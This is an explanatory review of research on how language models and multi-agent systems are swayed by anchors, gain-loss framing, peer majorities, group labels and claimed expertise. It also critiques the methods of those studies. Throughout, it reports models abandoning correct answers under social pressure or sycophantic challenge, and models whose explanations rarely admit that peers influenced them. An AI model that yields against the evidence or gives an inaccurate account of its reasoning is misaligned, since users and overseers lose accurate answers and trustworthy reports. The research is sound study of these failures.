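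In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, five models each answered a pricing task 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions. The paper measures anchoring with an index, usually the difference between the average estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. For comparison, the wheel-of-fortune medians give an index of 20/55, or 36%. GPT-4o had an index of 13.1% and GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, 5.7%. The other three models each gave the same answer in every run, whichever anchor they had read. These results show that models differ, but one scenario can't show that those three resist anchors in general.

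A suggested price can also sway a model after it has given its own recommendation. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" once often led Claude to drop its recommendation and adopt the suggested price, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its price more cautiously. The anchor's own effect, like that of peers, is only the part left after subtracting the changes that "Are you sure?" produces when no price is suggested.

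The opening offer in a negotiation can pull the other side's idea of a fair price towards it, but it also carries information about what the first side hopes to get. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations and found it weaker in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In a group of agents, the opening offer is both an anchor and the first speaker's opinion, so the two effects are hard to separate.

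Numbers from earlier steps of a task can affect models that grade other systems' work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concerns how earlier scores sway judges, and *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) concerns how a number in the prompt shifts how many errors a model reports. If each judge on a panel sees the previous judge's score, part of their agreement comes from seeing those scores.

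### The same outcomes as gains or losses

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four choices built like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Each put 600 units of something at risk, such as people or hectares of forest. The safe option saved a third of them for certain, and the risky one saved either all or none. One version of each choice stated what the safe option would save, and the other stated what it would lose.

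The framing gap is the percentage of runs in which a model picks the safe option when outcomes are worded as gains, minus the percentage when they are worded as losses. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the safe option in every run under gain wording and in 38% of runs under loss wording, a gap of 62 points. All six models chose the safe option more often under gain wording, as people usually do.

Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards gave details such as cost, timing and the worst case for both options.

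| Model | Gap with no cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap usually shrank, but not necessarily because information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details counted against the gamble. Under gain wording and without cards, four of the models already chose the safe option in 97% to 100% of runs, and the other two in 83% and 84%. Details that favoured the safe option could therefore change far more choices under loss wording, which narrows the gap by itself. The cards also described outcomes in both ways, so a model that opened the right two saw both wordings. Part of the drop in the gap between no cards and two cards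 may come from the format, since choosing cards added a step to the conversation.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the exact wording. Two paraphrases of the original scenarios kept every number and the gain or loss framing, yet the no-card gap differed by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, in which 400 people will die for certain. That scenario closely resembles the textbook problem, which the models may have recognised.

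### Gains and losses in advice

Zhang and colleagues tested wording in requests for advice, which is closer to how people use these systems. Their 240 decisions cover health, finance, law, and education and careers. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The model has to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

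Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 complete groups. A complete group is one decision, at one probability, for which a model gave valid answers to the gain, loss and neutral versions. The recommendation switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of groups, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common changes from gain to loss wording were from uncertain to no (1,301 groups) and from yes to uncertain (681). These made up 92% of all changes, so when loss wording changed the advice, it usually made it more negative.

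Every model was affected, at rates of 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Three annotators who did not know which version each response answered also rated the responses to loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

A user who mentions the chance of failure is probably worried about it, and an adviser may take account of this. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when a user's preferences are unclear. But the wording an agent receives in a group usually comes from a template or another program, so it doesn't reflect a user's worries.

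They also tried two remedies on 32 of the decisions, with three models. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities, whatever the phrasing, lowered the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Restating the probabilities in a standard sentence lowered it to 6.7%. The sentence gives both numbers, for example a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not.

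The second result is partly true by construction. The gain and loss versions differed only in the probability sentence, so they become the same prompt once both contain the standard sentence. The remaining 6.7% disagreement is close to the 7.1% found between repeated answers to one wording. The remedy removes the difference before the model reads the prompt, so the model itself is as sensitive to wording as before. Rewriting is still useful for a group of agents, because a program can do it once for all of them. But it works only where the difference is as easy to find and restate as a probability, and making advice consistent does not ensure that it is good.

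### A vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a vote in which some voters may die. Each model answered both versions 20 times, without contact with other models.

In Scenario A, every living human must choose between two options. Those who choose Option A survive, and those who choose Option B die if fewer than half of the people choose B. Scenario B describes the result for the group instead. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of answers to Scenario A and in 68.8% of answers to Scenario B.

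Wang and Zhang call the scenarios logically equivalent and attribute the difference to framing alone. The two texts can be compared case by case:

| Case | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, most choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B, most choose B | Not stated, but survival is implied | You survive |
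| You choose A, exact tie | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose B, exact tie | Not stated, but survival is implied | Not stated |

The two scenarios state different facts, although they never contradict each other and a reader who fills the gaps in the obvious way arrives at the same rules. An exact tie hardly matters in a vote of all humanity. The difference in the first row matters more, because Scenario A guarantees that Option A is safe, while Scenario B leaves the reader to infer it. Scenario B also omits the statement that every living human must choose. The 64.5-point difference therefore measures the combined effect of changing the emphasis and changing the stated facts. A version of Scenario B that added "those who choose A always survive" would separate these effects.

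Neither answer is simply the cooperative one, because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, and a vote for B helps others only if some of them choose B. In Scenario B, universal survival appears only as the result of a majority for B, which may be why so many models choose that option.

The percentages count refusals and unclear replies as not choosing B, which hides how complete some reversals were. The 14 Claude models gave 210 answers for A and none for B in Scenario A, then 200 for B and none for A in Scenario B. Their other replies were refusals or unclear. The three Mistral models went from no votes for B to 60 out of 60. The three DeepSeek models went from choosing B 25% of the time to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

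The 1,640 answers to each scenario are weaker evidence than 1,640 independent answers would be, because Wang and Zhang set the models to vary their answers very little. Each model answered 20 times, and its later answers add little to its first. The experiment also used only one pair of texts, and many of the 82 models, which come from 11 families, are closely related. Wang and Zhang propose that isolation makes framing effects stronger than they would be in a group that communicates, but they did not test such a group.

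### Whether written reasoning helps

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. In Wang and Zhang's data, models that showed their reasoning chose Option B 0.3% of the time in Scenario A and 25.4% in Scenario B. Models that did not show it chose Option B 5.4% of the time in Scenario A and 81.1% in Scenario B. The gap between the scenarios was 25 percentage points with visible reasoning and 76 without. Wang and Zhang present this comparison as exploratory. They did not assign reasoning at random, so the models that showed their reasoning may differ from the others in other ways.

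*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar division among 20 models that chose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, and gain or loss framing hardly affected them. Conversational models, which answer directly, were highly sensitive to the framing, more so than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Training seems to contribute to the difference, since the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

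However, Ge and colleagues measured framing differently from the other experiments. Their score for consistency is

$$1 - \text{average of } \bigl|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\bigr|$$

where $p$ is how often the model picks a given option in each version. A model gets a perfect score if it picks an option in the loss version exactly as often as it rejects it in the gain version. This makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into losses of the same size. Someone who prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a certain $60 should then prefer a certain loss of $60 to a 70% chance of losing $100. That tests whether a model treats gains and losses symmetrically, and not whether it sees through two descriptions of one outcome.

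The difference may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was stable in this experiment but changed almost a third of its recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' test. A choice between gambles has payoffs and probabilities, so a model that works through them reaches the same answer each time. A request for advice gives the probability of success but not how good success would be or how bad failure would be, so calculation can't settle the answer and the wording can influence it. Many questions that groups of agents discuss are like these requests for advice.

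The evidence suggests that using a model trained to reason helps more against numerical anchors than instructing a model to reason. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that, of the eleven models tested with SynAnchors, the larger models and the reasoning models were less susceptible. It also describes an earlier experiment, first posted in 2024, in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

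Much of this evidence concerns models that newer ones have replaced. The detailed anchoring results come from small open models and from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The card experiment used only models that answered directly, with Gemini's reasoning switched off. The newest models named in the gain-and-loss experiments are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the leading systems of December 2026. In the advice test, GPT-5 was more sensitive to wording than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which changed 29.2% of its recommendations, so there is little reason to assume that newer models are immune.

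## Experiments with scripted peers: pressure from a majority

Once the agents in a group start to answer, each one faces pressure from the others' choices as well as from the wording of the task. Experimenters can use scripted peers to measure the pressure from the others' choices separately.

Most of these studies adapt Asch's design in the same way. A model first answers multiple-choice questions alone, and the experimenters keep the ones it gets right. They then present each of these questions again, followed by a list of other participants' answers, which all name the same wrong option, and the model answers last.

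Asch could attribute errors to the group because people who judged his lines alone almost never erred. That is hard to reproduce with language models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* includes a version that uses rows of equals signs as the lines. Models with up to 4 billion parameters found the right match only 48% of the time, even without peers. Most studies therefore use exam questions and drop those the model gets wrong alone. But a question can also pass this screening because the model guessed correctly, and the model then has little basis for keeping its answer.

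Zhu and colleagues tested four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against one to nine peers. Conformity increased with the number of peers on both factual and opinion questions. The models also conformed more on harder material. Across 57 exam subjects, Llama-3-8B's accuracy when answering alone had a correlation of −0.78 with its conformity. On questions where the models later conformed, they had been less confident before seeing any peers' answers.

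Bayes' rule predicts this. Suppose a question has two options and each peer is independent and right 70% of the time. An agent that is 55% sure of its answer should switch after one peer disagrees, while an agent that is 95% sure should switch only after four do.

### Peers with a record

Weng and colleagues added a history to the design. Their test set, BenchForm, has 3,299 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answers them under five protocols, four of which include six scripted peers:

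- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct guidance:** all the peers give the correct answer first.
- **Wrong guidance:** all the peers give the same wrong answer first.
- **Trust:** the peers answer correctly in earlier rounds and wrongly in the last.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer wrongly in earlier rounds and correctly in the last.

Nobody tells the model which answers were right, so it has to judge for itself how accurate the peers have been. The table gives the conformity rate for the largest model in each of five series.

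| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The last column, for the doubt protocol, measures distrust rather than conformity, because the peers are right after having been wrong earlier, and a model that errs has moved away from them. Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers when peers were wrong but only 27.5% under the doubt protocol, because it kept following peers despite their earlier wrong answers.

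Some distrust of a peer with a bad record is reasonable. If a peer is right only 30% of the time on questions with two options, its choice of B should multiply the odds of B by 3/7. But a model may also let the peer's record sway it on a question it could have answered without help.

Weng and colleagues conclude that models form doubt more readily than trust. That is true on average, but not for GPT-4o or Qwen2-72B. A good record doesn't always increase conformity, since Gemma2-27B followed wrong peers less often after they had been right. Conversation length alone can't explain the doubt results. With the same number of peers and rounds, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six peers followed the doubt script and the other three did the opposite.

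The models' explanations do not reliably show whether peers swayed them. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain 514 answers that the protocols had changed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of others in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260.

### Current models and the choice of a word

BenchForm's models date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* tested six much newer ones: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The models had to fill a blank in each of ten sentences, such as one about hikers motivated by stories of a certain kind of view.

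1. The model fills the blank in 100 separate conversations. Any word that it writes at least five times counts as one it already favours.
2. Another model supplies words that the tested model never wrote. Their meanings are close to, somewhat similar to or far from that of its most frequent word.
3. In 100 new conversations, the tested model chooses from four options: two words under test and two fillers.
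4. It chooses again in 100 conversations for each group size, after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants all picked the same word. This is whichever of the two words under test the model chose less often alone.

The conformity shift measures the rise in how often the model picks the participants' word. The mean shift towards another favoured word was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten.

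| Word that the ten participants chose | Alternative | Mean shift | Questions with a clear increase at any group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another favoured word | Most frequent word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| New word, close in meaning | Most frequent word | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| New word, somewhat similar | Most frequent word | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| New word, distant in meaning | Most frequent word | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

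Some individual shifts were nearly complete. When GPT-6 Sol chose alone between "breathtaking" and "spectacular" for the hikers' view, it never picked "spectacular". It picked "spectacular" in 9 of 100 conversations after one participant had done so, and in 99 after two had. The mean shift towards a favoured word varied widely between models. With ten participants, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

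Following the group did little harm here, because both words suit the sentence. A distant word such as "obstructed" would spoil it, but no model's average shift towards distant words exceeded 2 points. These small shifts also show that the models don't simply copy whatever word the prompt repeats. The experiment didn't test what these models do when a group agrees on a plausible answer that is wrong. The large shifts towards close words suggest that a plausible error would spread more easily than an absurd one.

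The paper uses the new words to argue for something closer to normative influence, but a model that doesn't write a word hasn't necessarily rejected it. GPT-6 Luna never wrote "bashful" in the blank, but when given both options, it picked "bashful" over "shy" in 31 of 100 conversations before reading anyone else's choice.

The mean shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. This levelling off would make sense if peers share their mistakes. By Kish's formula, if the correlation between peers' errors is 0.5, five peers provide as much evidence as 1.67 independent ones, and ten provide as much as 1.82. But the formula can't explain why GPT-6 Sol shifted less with ten participants than with five, because extra agreement should never make an answer less likely to be right.

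### One ally among many opponents

An ally made a large difference to Asch's students, cutting their errors to about a quarter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested allies on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven peers each gave a bare letter, and between none and five of them gave the correct one. The conformity rate in this study counts only switches from a correct answer to the majority's wrong option. Without allies it averaged 13.3%, and with one ally 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The average hides a split by size:

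| Model size (parameters) | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 to 72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The first ally's weak effect is to be expected if a model counts each peer as a separate piece of evidence. When one of seven peers switches from the wrong answer to the right one, the wrong answer still leads by five votes. If each peer is right 70% of the time on a question with two options, that lead favours the wrong answer by 69 to 1. Counting peers this way also explains why conformity falls steeply once the allies approach a majority, but it can't explain why some of the smaller models conformed more with one ally than with none.

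Other experiments found more benefit from a single dissenter. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models. One correct dissenter lowered conformity by 7.5 points, to 15.3%, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, it lowered conformity by 16 points, to 54.9%. The paper attributes this to the dissenter's answer rather than to the break in unanimity.

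Zhu and colleagues' results point the other way. When they added a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer, conformity still fell, especially in the models that had conformed most. Such a dissenter doesn't support the correct answer, but the disagreement shows that some participants must be wrong, which is a reason to give all of them less weight.

A dissenter's record can matter too. In BenchForm's trust protocol, replacing one of the six peers with a dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%. The dissenter had been the only peer to answer wrongly in the earlier rounds, so the model had reason to discount it. Weng and colleagues suggest instead that a single dissenting opinion can increase conformity.

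### The model's own group and other groups

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether it matters who makes up the majority. Each peer was given a group label, and one sentence told the model which group it belonged to itself. The paper used three divisions: an arbitrary split into Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT models. All seven peers gave the same wrong answer.

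| Division | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Compared with the 13.3% for unlabelled peers, the models followed their own group a little more and the other group much less. The least meaningful label produced the largest drop. A human majority was the exception, at 11.8%, which is not reliably different from 13.3%. The models may have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human, so the label would have added little information.

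The effect of an ally, a peer who gave the correct answer, also depended on the group labels. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.7% with no ally. It rose to 21.4% when one of the seven peers was an ally from the other group, and was almost unchanged, at 16.4%, when the ally came from the model's own group. When the wrong majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

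One possible explanation is that a single outsider makes the model treat the question as a choice between groups. When all seven peers share the model's label, the label doesn't distinguish one answer from another, but once an outsider gives the correct answer, only the model's own group supports the wrong one. A system that mixes agents from several companies and labels them could produce the same situation whenever the agent from the minority company is right.

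Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% when peers were labelled as the model's own group and 5.6% when they were labelled as the other group, and neither rate differed reliably from 6.7%. The outsider's backfire effect also disappeared on average (8.0%). The experiment tested only open models of modest size, so it does not show whether labels sway the leading systems.

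### Testing for normative influence

A group label might work as a hint about who is reliable, so it doesn't separate normative from informational influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* addresses this with a question that has no correct answer, whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigns the model a private preference for one fruit, reports that a few other members prefer the other one, and asks for its vote. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit. The experimenters ran each version 120 times and averaged over prompts with the fruits swapped.

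They then varied one statement at a time. The last column of the table shows how many of the six models conformed more under the first statement than under the second.

| What varied | First statement | Second statement | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Everyone sees each member's vote | The ballot is secret | 4 |
| Evaluation | The vote counts in a performance review | It does not count | 5 |
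| Relationship | The peers are regular team members | The peers are strangers who will not meet the model again | 4 |
| Information | The peers have seen the room | The peers have not seen it | 5 |

The statements had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B voted with its peers every time once the vote was public, so further pressure could not raise its conformity rate. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote but conformed much more when the vote counted in a performance review. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, conformed more under the first statement in all four comparisons.

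The visibility test gives the strongest reason to call the influence "normative". Whether others can see a vote does not affect which fruit suits the room, so a model that used its peers only as evidence would have no reason to vote differently. The relationship test is weaker, because describing peers as regular colleagues may also suggest that they know the room or the group's tastes. Both versions of the evaluation test mention a performance review, so a difference between them could come from either the promise that the vote will not count or the warning that it will.

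Even the visibility result has more than one explanation. Models learn from text in which people often go along with a group when others are watching. Because the prompt casts the model as a member of a meeting, it may continue the scene in the same way without aiming to win approval. The task also makes it easy to yield, since little depends on the choice of fruit and the prompt assigned the preference. As in Wang and Zhang's vote, most of the models ran with almost no randomness, so the 120 repeats add little evidence. "Normative" can fairly describe a response to being watched, as long as it doesn't imply a motive.

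The experimenters also recorded Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity just before it voted. They subtracted the activity under a secret ballot from the activity under a public one, and did the same for informed and uninformed peers. In roughly the first 25 layers, or stages of processing, the two differences pointed in different directions, and in the last five they rapidly became more alike. The paper suggests that the two kinds of conformity have distinct mechanisms. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colour would produce different activity even if neither changed the vote.

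*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a stricter standard, based on tasks in which Bayes' rule gives the right amount of influence. It selects cases where the model's private evidence and the group's evidence exactly cancel. A model that then leans towards the group gives it more weight than the evidence warrants. Models leaned towards their private evidence in a medical task of medium uncertainty, but towards the group in a legal task of high uncertainty. The paper calls this preliminary evidence of normative influence, though a model that misjudges the strength of the group's evidence would behave the same way.

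### How many changes remain after re-asking

These distinctions don't matter if an answer would have changed without peer pressure. Some studies therefore include a matching control without that pressure, such as the "silent peers" condition in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026). *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares each agent's response with and without peers, starting from the same first answer.

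The researchers put 4,900 hard exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. In separate conversations, each agent reconsidered its answer without seeing its peers' answers, after seeing them, and after seeing them with the peers' reasoning. The peers' answers were real, but the peers could not respond, as in a scripted experiment.

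The following table, worked out from the totals that Hao and colleagues report, compares the first two conditions.

| | Changed when re-asked alone | Kept when re-asked alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after seeing peers' answers | 1,342 | 1,094 | 2,436 |
| Kept after seeing peers' answers | 581 | 2,183 | 2,764 |
| Total | 1,923 | 3,277 | 5,200 |

Agents changed 46.8% of their answers after seeing peers' answers (the raw flip rate), but they also changed 37.0% when re-asked with no peers. Of the flips with peers, 55.1% came from agents that also changed their answer when re-asked alone. Agents kept 3,277 answers when re-asked alone, but after seeing peers' answers they changed 960 of these (29.3%) to an answer that a peer had given. Hao and colleagues call this percentage the strict conformity rate.

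Even the strict rate is approximate. Some answers that stayed the same when the agent was re-asked once would have changed on a second attempt, so the 960 probably include changes that the peers did not cause. But the rule excludes every agent that changed its answer when re-asked alone, even if its peers determined which answer it switched to. Seeing peers may also make an agent less likely to change its answer, since 581 answers changed without them but not with them.

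How often models change their answers without seeing peers' answers depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtracting its rate without peers would give a negative peer effect. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. All the main rates come from questions on which copies of the model disagreed, where its answers were least stable.

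### Whether the remaining conformity does harm

Of the 960 strict changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Of the agents that were wrong and stable, 49% had no peer with the correct answer to adopt.

Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that could have been misled with agents that could have been corrected, after adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the initially wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the correct answer, while 24.4% of the initially correct agents switched to a wrong one.

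This seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' results, in which scripted peers misled models far more than they corrected them. The two studies used different models. Qu and colleagues also scripted unanimous groups, whereas Hao and colleagues used whatever answers the copies had given. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which makes correction less likely whatever the peers do. The balance of harm and benefit therefore depends on the questions, how often the peers are right, and how readily a model yields.

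Agents reached the correct answer far more often when more of their peers were correct. Hao and colleagues selected 250 cases in which GPT-4o gave a wrong answer and kept it when asked again, then constructed the answers of four peers. The agents reached the correct answer in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one correct peer against three who agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% with two correct peers, and 89.2% with three.

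In the original groups, the majority vote was initially right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions. Accuracy rose to 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions but made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more text.

Hao and colleagues then tried an instruction that urged agents to judge independently. They first tested it on agents that had answered correctly and kept their answer when asked again, choosing the 20% of these with the highest predicted risk of being misled. In that group, the instruction reduced harmful switches by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. But choosing these agents required knowing the correct answers, which a working system would not have.

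In the realistic version, a program ranked all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer, using only information from before the exchange. Among the top fifth, the instruction reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points, corrections by 2.1 points and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0). The program could predict fairly well whether an agent would adopt a peer's answer, but not whether that answer would be right.

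## Experiments on the source: rank, expertise and style of argument

The scripted peers in most conformity experiments differ only in the answers they give. In a working system, one agent may have the title of team leader, another may run on a stronger model, and another may write three paragraphs where the rest write a sentence. Researchers often call all of these differences "authority" or "expertise", although each gives a reader different information. A credential is a claim about the speaker that the reader usually can't check. A more capable author may have no label, so the difference appears only in the quality of the argument. A confident tone conveys how sure the speaker is, which may not match how often the speaker is right.

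### A stated credential

Hu and Qu's small models abandoned more correct answers when a panel of professors disagreed with them than when people identified by number did. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared the influence of domain experts, friends and other language models on Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three test sets. A sentence at the end of the prompt stated that one, three, five or nine members of one of these groups had all given the same answer. That answer had an even chance of being correct, whichever group it was attributed to.

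The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | Errors with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column gives the range across the four models. It matters because a model that would get a yes-or-no question wrong without advice will also match the wrong advice by accident. On reading comprehension, advice from nine other models therefore added only about 5 points, while advice from nine experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as other models. Since friends are human too, the effect seems to come from the word "expert" rather than from the source being human.

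For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the odds it gave to each answer. On reading comprehension, nine wrong experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900 on average, nine models by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. By Bayes' rule, these factors would be correct if the nine sources were independent and each was right 71% of the time for experts, 60% for models and 56% for friends. So this model's trust in experts was not extreme, and the problem was that these experts were no more accurate than chance.

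In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed the answer they had given alone. They did so in 7% to 13% of cases when the human was an expert and in 4% to 10% when the human was a friend. When they did change, they moved to the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, but to the friend's only 28% to 40%.

The order of the answers may explain part of the preference for a model over a friend, because the example prompt gives the human's answer first and the model's last. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end made all five tested models more likely to accept it, by up to 9.9 points. The experts' answer came first, so order can't explain their influence.

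The same five models also followed several authorities far more often than a single authority, which would be reasonable if the authorities were independent. A claim's position in the prompt is no reason to change an answer.

### Why studies of claimed expertise disagree

Some experiments have found almost no effect of expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with a user mainly because the user has stated an opinion, regardless of the expertise the user claims. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes this conclusion. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user or another source at the expense of accuracy.) The 2026 paper discusses an experiment in which expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4%, and suggests two reasons for the small effect.

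First, that experiment described a speaker's skill, as in "advanced", without giving a title such as "Board-Certified Physician", which is a recognised credential that fits a medical question. Second, the speakers described themselves. Anyone can type "I am a professor", so a model may discount that claim more than a third party's statement that a physician chose option B.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), users objected to a model's answer to an economics question, and models generally yielded more as the user's apparent expertise rose. The three levels were a neutral objection, an assertive one and one from an expert in the field, so tone may explain part of the increase. To separate expertise from tone, a test could keep the objection word for word and change only the user's stated job title. A second test could then change only who reports that title.

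### An assigned role

A role label can affect a discussion through both the agent that reads it and the agent that plays the role. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. One had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative roles. The agents took turns for 12 messages, with General Public speaking first. At several points, the experimenters asked General Public to score both texts, without adding the scores to the conversation. They then counted how often its preference matched the preference the authoritative agent held after its first message.

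Choi and colleagues group the roles by whether their power comes from formal office, personal respect or specialist knowledge. Averaging their figures for each group gives the following rises in agreement, in percentage points, between General Public's first message and the fourth message of the discussion.

| Model and test set | Judge, foreman, management | Supervisor, leader, mentor | Specialist, expert, attorney |
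|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

They conclude that formal office has the least influence. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek R1's don't. Each role took part in only 60 or 80 discussions per test set, so a single discussion can shift a result by more than a percentage point. DeepSeek R1's results also had less room to change, because its agents agreed in 78% to 93% of cases at the start.

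One agent in these discussions always had an authoritative role, so the results couldn't show whether two general agents, which have no such role, would have converged just as much. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the conversation identical and changed only the role labels. They conclude that the authoritative agents keep to their positions, while the general agents are flexible but don't actively conform. On this account, a title works largely by making the agent that holds it more likely to keep its opening position.

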